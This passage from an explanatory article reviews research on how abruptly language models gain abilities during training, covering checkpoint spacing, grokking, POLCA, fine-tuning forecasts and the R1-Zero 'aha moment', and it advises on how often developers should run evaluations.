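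Replacing these patterns recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints, and replacing fewer recovered less. In the digit task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, much like the pair of heads behind induction. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck. The rest of the earlier model could already use the right attention pattern when it had one. But the earlier model was not necessarily close to doing the task, because in a copying task the attention pattern itself identifies the answer. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the prompt they were testing, which makes a large recovery more likely.

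In seven of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the model could solve every prompt in the copying task. The sets of important heads for two different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% for heads chosen at random. So the model uses some of the same heads for different prompts, even when it starts to solve them at different steps.

### An artificial task with a known answer

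Nobody knows which attention pattern is correct for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task with a known correct pattern. The model is given 16 random bits and has to output 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and the hard part is choosing the right three.

A model with one layer and eight heads learned the output bits abruptly and mostly one at a time. The loss on a bit would stay flat for a long time and then fall to almost nothing. In the attention patterns the paper shows for one of these drops, two heads still attend almost evenly to all the inputs at step 2,500, but by step 3,000 they pick out the right ones together.

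That 500-step interval is half as long as the gap between Pythia checkpoints, but it covers 5% of training because these runs lasted only about 10,000 steps, while a Pythia gap covers 0.7%. Steps in the two settings also aren't equivalent, because the models and batches differ so much. The result from the artificial setting shows the same sequence of events in a case where the researchers could check the pattern against the right answer, but it doesn't show that the jumps in Pythia took fewer than 500 steps.

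They also gave the model a hint by adding a bonus to its attention weights for the correct inputs. On a harder version of the task, with eight relevant bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the hint. With the hint, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps, and the loss fell smoothly.

A second task shows that the same skill can appear gradually or suddenly. A row of coloured cells changes according to a rule, and each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The model has to work out the rule from earlier rows. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped sharply, and the flat stretch grew with the length of the row. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. The rule was no more complicated, but the model had to find the three relevant cells in a much longer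 row.

### 120 onsets in small models

In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) used checkpoints spaced closely enough to follow some rises in ability through several of them. Billa trained one model at each of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and arithmetic. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 24 skills per model and 120 onsets in all. Billa estimates that these onsets carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, because the levels of a task are closely related.

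Checkpoints were saved every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps, every 500 up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 after that. Runs of 100,000 steps had about 206 checkpoints, and the two largest models, which trained for longer, had about 255. Each checkpoint was tested on 1,000 questions per skill. A skill's onset was the first of at least five consecutive checkpoints with accuracy above 10%. Guessing would score below 1%. The table gives some onsets at the middle difficulty level.

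| Task | 405,000 parameters | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | 25 million | 85 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 6,000 | 8,500 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| Remainder after division | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Sorting five digits | 9,000 | 7,500 | 6,500 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Multiplying one digit by two | 19,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 |

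On the harder tasks, larger models usually learned earlier, as in Pythia. The exception was the smallest model, which learned addition and multiplication before the next size up. That could be chance, since there was only one run per size. The recorded onsets for copying were identical, but the true onsets could differ by up to 100 steps.

The rule of five passes removes lucky scores, but it becomes stricter as the run goes on. Five checkpoints span 400 steps at the start, 2,000 in the middle and 8,000 late in training. A skill that lasted for 5,000 steps would count early on but might not near the end.

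Billa also raised the threshold from 10% to 50%, and the onsets of the hard tasks moved by less than 15%, which limits how long the first half of the rise took. For an onset at step 12,000, it took less than 1,800 steps, or at most three checkpoint gaps. For the latest onset in the study, at step 56,000, the limit is 8,400 steps. These limits are small compared with the training that came before, but the rise could still have lasted several times longer than the gaps that contain the jumps in Pythia. Billa reports a single limit for all the hard tasks, so the actual rises may have been much faster.

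### Internal changes before the onset

Billa also looked for internal changes that came before the new skills. The most useful measure was RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions a model's internal activity uses when it works on a task. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of the activity in each direction (strictly, the singular values scaled to add up to 1), then

RankMe = exp(−Σ *s*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ).

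RankMe is 4 when activity is spread equally over four directions and 1 when it is all in a single direction. It fell sharply on every task during the first 200 steps and later recovered. On the remainder task, it fell to about 2 in models of every size.

On the hard tasks, RankMe changed before accuracy in every case in the two smallest models and in 75% of cases in the next two. In the smallest model, the median lead was about 700 steps. Two problems make these results less certain. For the 25-million-parameter model, Billa reports a rate of 25% across all tasks, which is inconsistent with 75% on the hard ones, since they make up about half the total. Billa also measures leads in checkpoints, whose spacing grows 20-fold during a run, and describes a correction for uneven spacing only for Pythia.

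An early change is also of limited use if it doesn't show which skill is coming. RankMe separated hard tasks from easy ones, but anyone could do that from the task descriptions. Some models learned the same two tasks in opposite orders. For those pairs of tasks, early RankMe values predicted the reversal only 26% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

RankMe did not give the same warning on Pythia. Billa tested all 154 checkpoints of the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, using seven sets of prompts on subjects such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall. In the smaller model, RankMe changed after behaviour did, and in the larger one the results were mixed. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Billa tested 17 checkpoints between steps 50,000 and 80,000, around a known jump in arithmetic ability near step 65,000. RankMe declined steadily on all seven sets and showed no distinctive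 change at the jump.

Billa's explanation is that ordinary text doesn't divide into separate tasks, so many skills develop at once and blur each other's signals. The prompt sets were also small, with 16 to 200 examples each, and Billa acknowledges that noise could account for some of the failure.

### Grammar in Pythia-1B

Some changes look sudden when plotted on one kind of axis but not on another. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tested whether a Pythia model with a billion parameters prefers the verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the keys are" over "the keys is". The model scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, after 128 million training tokens and above 90% by 4 billion.

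Measured in steps, the rise runs from about step 64 to step 2,000, which takes up 1.4% of a linear axis but 29% of a logarithmic one. The Pythia schedule includes four checkpoints within the rise, at steps 128, 256, 512 and 1,000, so the change is visible in stages.

Bayazit and colleagues call it a phase transition, but they also noticed a smaller bend at about a billion tokens, which suggests that the model learned some kinds of agreement, such as with irregular plurals, before harder kinds in which another clause separates the subject from the verb. Their analysis of the model's internal features supports this. Features that mattered at a billion tokens responded to particular word endings, such as "-ists", while one that mattered mainly at 4 billion responded more generally to plural nouns for people.

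They tested models of about the same size from two other families. OLMo improved in stages, at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. BLOOM, a multilingual family, had improved on every subtask by 6 billion tokens. The earlier BLOOM checkpoint they singled out was at 550 million tokens, and the model could have improved in several stages during the 11-fold increase in training between the two.

### Why averages rise smoothly

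The grammar score is an average over many sentences, so it can hide sudden jumps on individual sentences. In an invented test of 100 questions, a model might learn each question in a single step, at times spread evenly between steps 20,000 and 60,000. The average score would rise by 2.5 points every 1,000 steps and take 32,000 steps to go from 10% to 90%. The average could be exactly the same if the model instead improved slowly on all 100 questions over the same period. Plotting each question separately would distinguish the two cases, but testing more checkpoints would not.

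The artificial task with 16 output bits is a small version of this. The total loss comes down in visible steps because only 16 bits contribute to it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that the same thing happens in language models, with so many skills that the steps merge into a smooth curve. They suppose that a model learns in indivisible units, which they call quanta, and takes the most useful ones first. The share of text that needs the *k*th unit falls as a power law,

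share(*k*) ∝ *k*^(−(*a* + 1)),

and learning a unit lowers the loss on its share of the text by a fixed amount. Adding up the units that a model still lacks after learning *n* of them gives

remaining loss ∝ *n*^(−*a*), approximately.

This is the kind of power law that researchers see in real loss curves, although every unit arrives all at once.

With *a* = 0.5, for example, the first unit accounts for 38% of the possible improvement, the tenth for 1.2% and the hundredth for 0.04%. The first would be obvious in a graph of the loss, but the hundredth would be too small to distinguish from the noise. The share of the improvement still to come is 24% after 10 units, 7.6% after 100 and 2.4% after 1,000.

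The model explains how skills can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, but a smooth loss curve isn't evidence for it, because gradual learning would produce one too. The evidence has to come from individual skills. Michaud's group had identified continuing a numbered list as one of the model's units in Pythia, and Baherwani and colleagues found that this ability appears between two consecutive checkpoints. This is one successful check, on a task that already looked promising. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can identify the units only after training, and that the units they find often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise.

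Averages over different skills can also follow different curves in the same run. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Accuracy on a broad grammar benchmark reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then barely changed. The average over 17 simple skills, including changing word forms and answering questions about a passage, was still rising at the end. Neither average shows how quickly the models learned any one item.

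### Larger models and longer runs

Nearly all of these results come from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The main exception is the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model in the induction-head study, which has the same closely spaced early checkpoints as the smaller ones. Other studies of larger models have usually had much wider gaps between checkpoints. Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, for example, had a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

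Liu and colleagues estimated when in training models learned each of 91 tasks, and several of their models had 7 to 13 billion parameters. They describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens are 50 billion apart on average. At that spacing, the entire Pythia run would fit into six gaps, and any rise in performance that took less than 50 billion tokens could look like a jump.

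The researchers chose this spacing to study the order in which models learn tasks, not how abruptly they learn them. The order was similar across models. The rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, even though the model families had different training data. Some of the agreement may come from tasks that neither model in a pair learned, since those tie for last in both rankings. The correlations also dropped substantially when the researchers defined onset relative to each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

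Public checkpoints would allow a closer look at some larger models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which studies how character traits take shape inside models, notes that OLMo-3-7B has a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens in a run of roughly 6 trillion. Relative to the length of the run, these checkpoints are ten times closer together than Pythia's. The study used 17 of the OLMo checkpoints, close together at the start and more than a trillion tokens apart towards the end. Apertus-8B has a checkpoint only about every 210 billion tokens, so a change like the one in induction heads would be over long before the first checkpoint.

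In long runs, noise in the test scores can limit the detection of sudden jumps more than checkpoint spacing does. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and web search, tested 54 checkpoints over 4.19 trillion tokens, or one every 78 billion on average. On three benchmarks, the difference between neighbouring checkpoints reflected sampling noise as much as any change in ability. The report therefore also gives averages over five checkpoints. In the middle of the run, each average covers 250 to 500 billion tokens, so it would blur a jump that individual checkpoints might have shown with larger tests.

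## Progress that begins before a test detects it

Testing a model at every training step would show exactly when it first passes a test, but the ability may have been developing long before that. At least three points in training could count as its beginning. The internal onset is when the mechanism behind the ability starts to form. The aided onset is when the model can first show the ability with extra help, such as a hint or a little further training. The unaided onset, which most studies report, is when the model first shows the ability under ordinary test conditions.

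A test can show when a model starts answering correctly, but not when the internal changes that led to those answers took place. Fossils have a similar limit, since they can date the first recognisable feature of a lineage but not its earlier split from its relatives.

### Grokking on a small arithmetic task

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network during grokking, when it memorises its training examples long before it can answer new ones. They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 plus 71 is 126, so the answer is 13.

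There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network trained on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs, and the researchers tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network turns numbers into angles. It represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of *wa*, where

*w* = 2π*k*/113

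and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to *a* turns the angle through *k* full circles, which changes nothing, so the network gets the remainder without having to divide. It combines the two inputs using the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and the matching one for sines. It then scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over several frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right. With only *k* = 1, an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

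Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They then used the same idea to track the mechanism through training with two measures. Restricted loss is calculated with only the five frequencies kept, so it falls as the angle method starts to work. Excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

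| Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Main change in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls | memorises the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises | builds the angle method |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | sheds the memorised answers |

The mechanism was therefore forming for about 8,000 epochs while test performance did not improve. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The angle method works with smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it and then removes what remains of the memorised answers. The network never grokked without weight decay or something similar.

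This is strong evidence that a sudden jump on a test can follow a gradual internal change. But the measures couldn't have been used to predict the jump, because the researchers identified the five frequencies to track by studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this limitation is typical of such measures. Billa's RankMe doesn't require knowing the mechanism first, but it was a much less consistent guide.

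The length of the delay is also weak evidence about language models. Nanda and colleagues found no delay when there was enough training data. Instead, the loss on training pairs and the loss on new pairs fell sharply together. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the starting parameters.

### Splitting a smooth loss curve

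Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for internal changes without knowing the mechanism in advance. Even the loss on a single example can hide separate changes, because one example may need several skills. In 268 + 475, getting the tens digit right requires adding 6 and 7 and also carrying a 1 from the units. If a model learns to add digits first and to carry later, the loss on that digit reflects both improvements.

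Their method, called POLCA, separates such changes by treating training as movement through a space with one dimension for each parameter.

1. At regular points in training, the researchers find the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For each example and each direction, they estimate how much the movement between two checkpoints changed the loss: change ≈ slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance². The slope and curvature describe that example's loss along the direction.
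3. They add up these changes over time, which gives every example a separate loss curve for each direction.
4. They drop directions and examples for which the loss rises overall. For each remaining direction, a clustering program then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes and timing.

They count a breakthrough as hidden if the curves in a group bend most sharply after the overall loss has flattened out.

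Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They measured the loss on 5,000 answer digits every 20 steps. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by position, such as tens or hundreds. Carries made up at most 51% of any of these groups, compared with 97% of one POLCA group. Hidden breakthroughs appeared in 35.5% of the POLCA groups but in none of the ordinary-loss groups.

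The 97% is the best result from many groups, and POLCA had more chances to produce a good result because it repeats the grouping for each direction. But POLCA's second direction alone gave a group with 90% carries, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

The method also found groups in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions the researchers kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose these descriptions partly by hand, so they are weaker evidence than the carries.

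A breakthrough along one direction doesn't necessarily change what the model does, because movement in other directions can offset it. These results therefore help show when an ability begins to develop inside the model, but not when the model can first use it unaided. POLCA also needs closely spaced checkpoints, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect it to work less well on larger models, where saving so many may not be feasible.

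### Predicting unaided success from fine-tuned models

Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, which requires a checkpoint where the ability has already appeared. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of one task, needs only the weaker model. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it to forecast when stronger models would succeed without fine-tuning.

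They worked with checkpoints from OpenLLaMA, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Like Du and colleagues, they compared models by their training loss, and they fitted each benchmark with

accuracy = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0).

Accuracy stays at the guessing level *B* until the loss falls to *E*, and then rises in a straight line. Fine-tuning raised *E*, so weaker models began to beat chance, and more fine-tuning examples raised it further. Snell and colleagues described the shift by

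*E*(*D*) = *k*(ln *D*)^*a* + *C*,

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other letters are constants to fit. To predict the unaided onset, they set *D* to the number of solved examples in an ordinary test prompt.

They fitted the formula using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which performed at or near the level of guessing without fine-tuning. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true onset in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They then left out the later 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful prediction. The last column shows how much more computation went into the first model to succeed without fine-tuning than into the best model used for the forecast.

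| Benchmark | Task | Computation ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | school maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The formula can locate the onset only if some of the fine-tuned models already beat chance. Fine-tuning therefore probably moved the onset on MMLU by a factor of at least four in computation.

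On a harder test, a programming benchmark called APPS, Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. Using fine-tuned versions, Snell and colleagues predicted that models without fine-tuning would begin to succeed about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. They converted this to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check it against. If 0.15 nats separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, a forecast that is off by only 0.1 nats can still be far off in model size.

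Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up the ability's development. The forecast can work either way, but the answer affects what we can conclude from when the ability first appears with fine-tuning. If a few hundred examples are enough, the model probably already had most of what it needed, but if it takes tens of thousands, the fine-tuning may have taught the skill.

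### The "aha moment"

A well-known dispute about when abilities begin concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and the training program makes the rewarded ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described R1-Zero, which was trained this way from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning one that hasn't yet had this kind of training. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the output had the required format. Partway through training, the model stopped working on an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again. DeepSeek-AI described the aha moment as a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait".

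In their counts, a group of ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. "Wait", counted alone, was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and answers became much longer. Longer answers have more room for every word, so this could explain part of the spike.

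Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 maths questions and found that the model already reconsidered its work in some answers. In one, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." To limit false positives when identifying such answers, they combined a search for phrases such as "double-check" with classification by another language model. Reinforcement learning then made this existing behaviour more frequent.

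They counted a question if at least one of eight answers showed reflection, which makes a rare behaviour look more common. If 5% of answers contained reflection, about 34% of questions would count. They also left "wait" out of the search phrases because it produced too many false positives, so their counts don't directly test DeepSeek-AI's claim about that word.

Reflection can appear even earlier when the prompt encourages it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints from the original training of OLMo-2 models on six sets of problems. Each prompt contained faulty reasoning followed by the cue "Wait,". Models explicitly corrected at least one error that the researchers had planted in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and at least one of their own errors in 154. These counts require only one success per combination, which is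 more likely with more problems. The problem sets based on models' own errors were mostly much smaller, which may account for some of the difference.

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning only amplifies reflection. *SRPO* (2025), a report on another large training run, found that the model rarely checked its work early in reinforcement learning but gradually did so more often. The report concluded that the model had developed the ability to verify its own work. The finding is also compatible with a low rate of checking from the start, because the model did some checking even early on.

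*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, tracing the word "wait" through many models' training histories. Eighteen of the models had gone straight to reinforcement learning from a base model that did not use the word. Their accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of them "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. In the other, it reached 0.29.

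In OLMo-3, the use of the word "wait" came from training data. The word occurred 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main training on general text and 4.03 times after the next stage, whose data included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0. Another version of reinforcement learning from the same base model didn't raise it, so the increase depended on the training method.

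Reinforcement learning also strengthened the connection between the word "wait" and errors, though Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose this connection. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic mistake added, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it followed 47% of the faulty solutions and 20% of the correct ones. Afterwards, it followed 74% and 25%.

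The evidence counts against the idea that reinforcement learning usually creates this behaviour from nothing. It is weaker for R1-Zero, because the models Kou and colleagues followed through reinforcement learning had at most 32 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeek-V3-Base. A model can also reconsider its work without writing "wait".

### How far back can an ability go?

If faint signs count as the beginning of an ability, it is hard to decide which signs are too faint to count, because even an untrained language model has a tiny chance of producing any given correct answer. On the invented S-shaped curve used above to define onset, the onset date gets steadily earlier as the threshold falls.

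| Threshold | Onset |
|---|---|
| 50% | step 40,300 |
| 1% | step 36,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | step 31,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | step 27,700 |

Each hundredfold cut in the threshold makes the onset about 4,200 steps earlier. The objection is therefore correct if any success rate above zero counts, but not once researchers set a threshold. They should set it before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one that makes the ability look early, late or sudden.

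Kou and colleagues registered their threshold of 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in advance. The choice still affects the result. OLMo-3 was already at 0.04 after its main training, so a threshold of 0.03 would have put the onset of "wait" in that stage. But any threshold from 0.05 to 4 gives the same later stage, so this date is much less arbitrary than one that moves with every small change in the threshold.

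d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, set three thresholds for an aha moment on a given question at a given checkpoint:

- At every earlier checkpoint, the model's success rate on the question was below the first threshold.
- At every earlier checkpoint, the share of answers in which the model changed its approach partway through was below the second.
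- At this checkpoint, answers with such a change are right more often than answers overall, by more than the third.

The researchers chose the thresholds on separate data and applied the definition to reinforcement learning runs with 10 to 20 tested checkpoints each. Aha moments were rare even when they loosened the first two thresholds. These estimates are rough because they are based on only eight answers per question at each checkpoint and sampling setting. A model that solves a question 20% of the time would fail all eight attempts 17% of the time, so some models that seemed unable to solve a question at earlier checkpoints may just have been unlucky.

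Changes of approach, including those that did not meet the definition, seldom helped. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 14% of maths answers with a change of approach were right, compared with 33% of those without one. A gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question, so any tendency for hard questions to prompt more changes of approach does not fully explain it.

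When researchers asked the model to reconsider its answers, its accuracy on the maths questions rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The prompt turned about 50,600 wrong answers into right ones and about 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. All the prompts they tried had similar wording, so a different request for more work might have the same effect. The model could often correct itself when prompted, at a stage when it rarely did so without a prompt. Giving a single date for the start of this ability would hide that difference.

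Defining an aided onset therefore requires a limit on the help as well as a threshold for the success rate. The limit could be a particular prompt, a number of fine-tuning examples or, with repeated sampling, a number of attempts. For an internal onset, a threshold isn't enough, because almost any internal measure will pass some level early in training. Researchers also need to show that the ability depends on what they measured, as Nanda and colleagues did by removing the five frequencies.

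## How often to evaluate a model during training

A developer who saved enough checkpoints needs only a few tests to work out after training when an ability began. Learning of a dangerous ability in time to act is harder, because it depends on the tests the developer ran during training.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The number of answers that a testing programme needs is

checkpoints × questions per checkpoint × seeds,

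so with a fixed total, more of one means less of another. Take an invented budget of 60,000 answers for one run of 100,000 steps, in which accuracy rises from 0 to 100% along a logistic curve. Suppose that a test finds the ability once it has a 95% chance of getting at least one right answer. The last two columns show when that happens on average, relative to the step at which accuracy reaches 50%.

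| Checkpoints | Questions at each | Gap | Rise 8,000 steps wide | Rise 800 steps wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 10,000 steps | 8,800 steps before | 3,600 steps after |
| 20 | 3,000 | 5,000 steps | 10,100 steps before | 1,200 steps after |
| 100 | 600 | 1,000 steps | 9,100 steps before | 460 steps before |
| 200 | 300 | 500 steps | 8,100 steps before | 590 steps before |

Of these four schedules, 20 large tests find the slow rise earliest and 200 small ones find the fast rise earliest. The best gap follows from two delays. With *K* checkpoints in a run of *T* steps, the average wait for the next test is *T*/(2*K*). Each test also has only 1/*K* of the questions. Early in a logistic rise of width *w*, the success rate grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every *w*/4.4 steps, so the smaller tests delay detection by (*w*/4.4) ln *K*. The sum of the two delays is smallest when

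gap = *T*/*K* = *w*/2.2,

or just under half the transition width. For the jumps between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, which took fewer than 1,000 steps, that means tests no more than about 450 steps apart. Nobody knows the width before the ability appears, though, which is a reason to start with a coarse schedule and refine it.

Spreading the same 60,000 answers over ten seeds allows, for example, 20 checkpoints per run with 300 questions each. The slow rise then becomes visible only about 5,900 steps before its midpoint, instead of 10,100, but the researcher can see whether some runs learn the skill much later than others or not at all.

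Training with extra seeds takes far more computation than generating the answers. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it without training. If each question and answer takes 500 tokens, all of them together take about 0.003% as much computation as a training run on 300 billion tokens. Nine more seeds require nine more runs. Researchers who can do only one run therefore have little reason to limit short automated tests, but no number of tests on that run will show how much the result depends on chance.

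### Even, logarithmic and mixed spacing

The next table compares three ways to place 20 tests in a run of 100,000 steps. The logarithmic schedule starts at step 1 and multiplies the step number by about 1.8 each time. The mixed schedule doubles from step 100 to step 3,200 and then spaces the other 14 tests evenly. The average delay is calculated for reliable tests and an onset that is equally likely at any step.

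| Schedule | Longest gap | Average delay | An ability that begins at step 600 is found at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5,000 steps | 2,500 steps | step 5,000 |
| Logarithmic | 45,400 steps | 14,700 steps | step 785 |
| Mixed | 6,900 steps | 3,400 steps | step 800 |

Even spacing covers the start of training poorly. Pythia models learn to copy repeated sequences between steps 512 and 1,000, and an even schedule with 20 tests could not separate that change from any other in the first 5,000 steps. Logarithmic spacing covers the start well but leaves almost the last half of the run untested. The mixed schedule, which resembles Pythia's, also covers the start well and adds only 900 steps to the average delay.

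The longest gap between tests can matter more than the number of tests, as it did in Hohmann and colleagues' simulated rocks. On the logarithmic schedule, one extra test halfway through the last gap would cut the average delay by about 5,200 steps, while unlimited extra tests before that gap would cut it by only 4,400.

A developer can also limit each gap between evaluations to a percentage of the training done so far. On the schedule Billa used, no gap after step 2,000 is longer than 5% of the preceding training. But the gaps still reach 2,000 steps in the second half of a 100,000-step run, so a late ability that rises within 1,000 steps would look like a jump.

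### Save many checkpoints, test a few

In adaptive testing, the developer chooses each checkpoint to test after seeing the earlier results. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps of a 100,000-step run but at first tests only every 10,000 steps. If the model fails one test and passes the next, there are 99 untested checkpoints between them. A binary search of those checkpoints narrows the interval between failure and success to 100 steps in at most seven more tests, for a total of at most 17. Twenty evenly spaced tests would narrow it only to 5,000 steps.

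The search dates the onset precisely, but the developer still learns of the ability only at the next scheduled test, on average 5,000 steps after the onset. Early warning therefore requires short gaps between scheduled tests.

Saving checkpoints takes storage rather than computation. In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion parameters would fill 200 terabytes. A developer who can't keep them all could delete most of the checkpoints between two tests with the same score, while keeping all those between tests where the score changed.

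Binary search works only if a model never loses the ability. Baherwani and colleagues tested the final checkpoint first and searched only if the model passed there, so an ability that a model gained and later lost would count as never learned. A temporary loss can also hide an earlier onset. If a Pythia model has an ability from step 30,000 to step 45,000 and again from step 90,000, it fails the first midpoint test, near step 71,000, and the search then covers only later checkpoints.

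Evenly spaced tests on both sides of the bracket can show whether the ability appeared earlier or lapsed later. If the search puts the onset at step 60,000, 20 tests before it would reveal any earlier appearance that lasted more than about 3,000 steps, provided the tests are reliable. The model should pass every test after the onset. Appearances or lapses shorter than the spacing between tests could still go unnoticed, so the report of the onset should give that spacing.

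A single wrong result can also send the search permanently into the wrong half. If each of the roughly eight tests for a Pythia run has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 34%. Because the search requires so few tests, the developer can use thousands of questions in each one, and should repeat the tests at both ends of the final bracket with new questions.

### Recreating a checkpoint that nobody saved

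Sometimes the saved checkpoints are too far apart. If a model fails at step 60,000 and passes at step 61,000, the developer can restart training from step 60,000 and save a copy every ten steps. For Pythia, this means repeating 0.7% of the training run.

To do this, the developer needs the weights, the original run's text in the same order, its learning rates and random choices, and the optimiser's state. The optimiser's state is a running record of recent adjustments that affects the size and direction of the next ones. It usually takes up more space than the weights, so public checkpoints often leave it out.

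At step 61,000, the developer should compare the new weights with the saved ones. If they match, the new checkpoints almost certainly fill the gap in the original record, as Rydel's did for small networks. If they differ, the new run is only similar to the original, and its onset may fall at a different step. Several restarts would then show how much the onset varies. If it always falls within the same 50 steps, the original onset probably did too.

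### What a report of a sudden ability should include

A claim that an ability appeared suddenly is hard to assess without six details: the checkpoint gap, the horizontal axis, the threshold, the scoring rule, the number of questions and the number of seeds. An adequate report could be as short as this:

> Accuracy on 1,000 addition problems, scored by exact match, rose from 6% at step 60,000 to 94% at step 61,000 in one run. We tested no checkpoints in between. The onset, defined as 50% accuracy, lies between those steps. The graph uses a linear step axis.

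A reader can tell from this that the rise from 10% to 90% probably took fewer than 1,000 steps, that exact-match scoring may have made it sharper, and that with another seed it might happen at a different step. If the report left out the gap between checkpoints, the reader could not tell a rise that took 900 steps from one that took 20,000. A report that compares model sizes should list every size tested and say that each point is a separate model.

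Publishing the result for each question also helps. At every checkpoint, Billa recorded which of the 1,000 questions the model got right, along with the average log-probability of the right answers. With records like these, other researchers can apply a different threshold or check whether a smooth average hides sudden changes on single questions, without running the model again.

### Testing intervals in company policies

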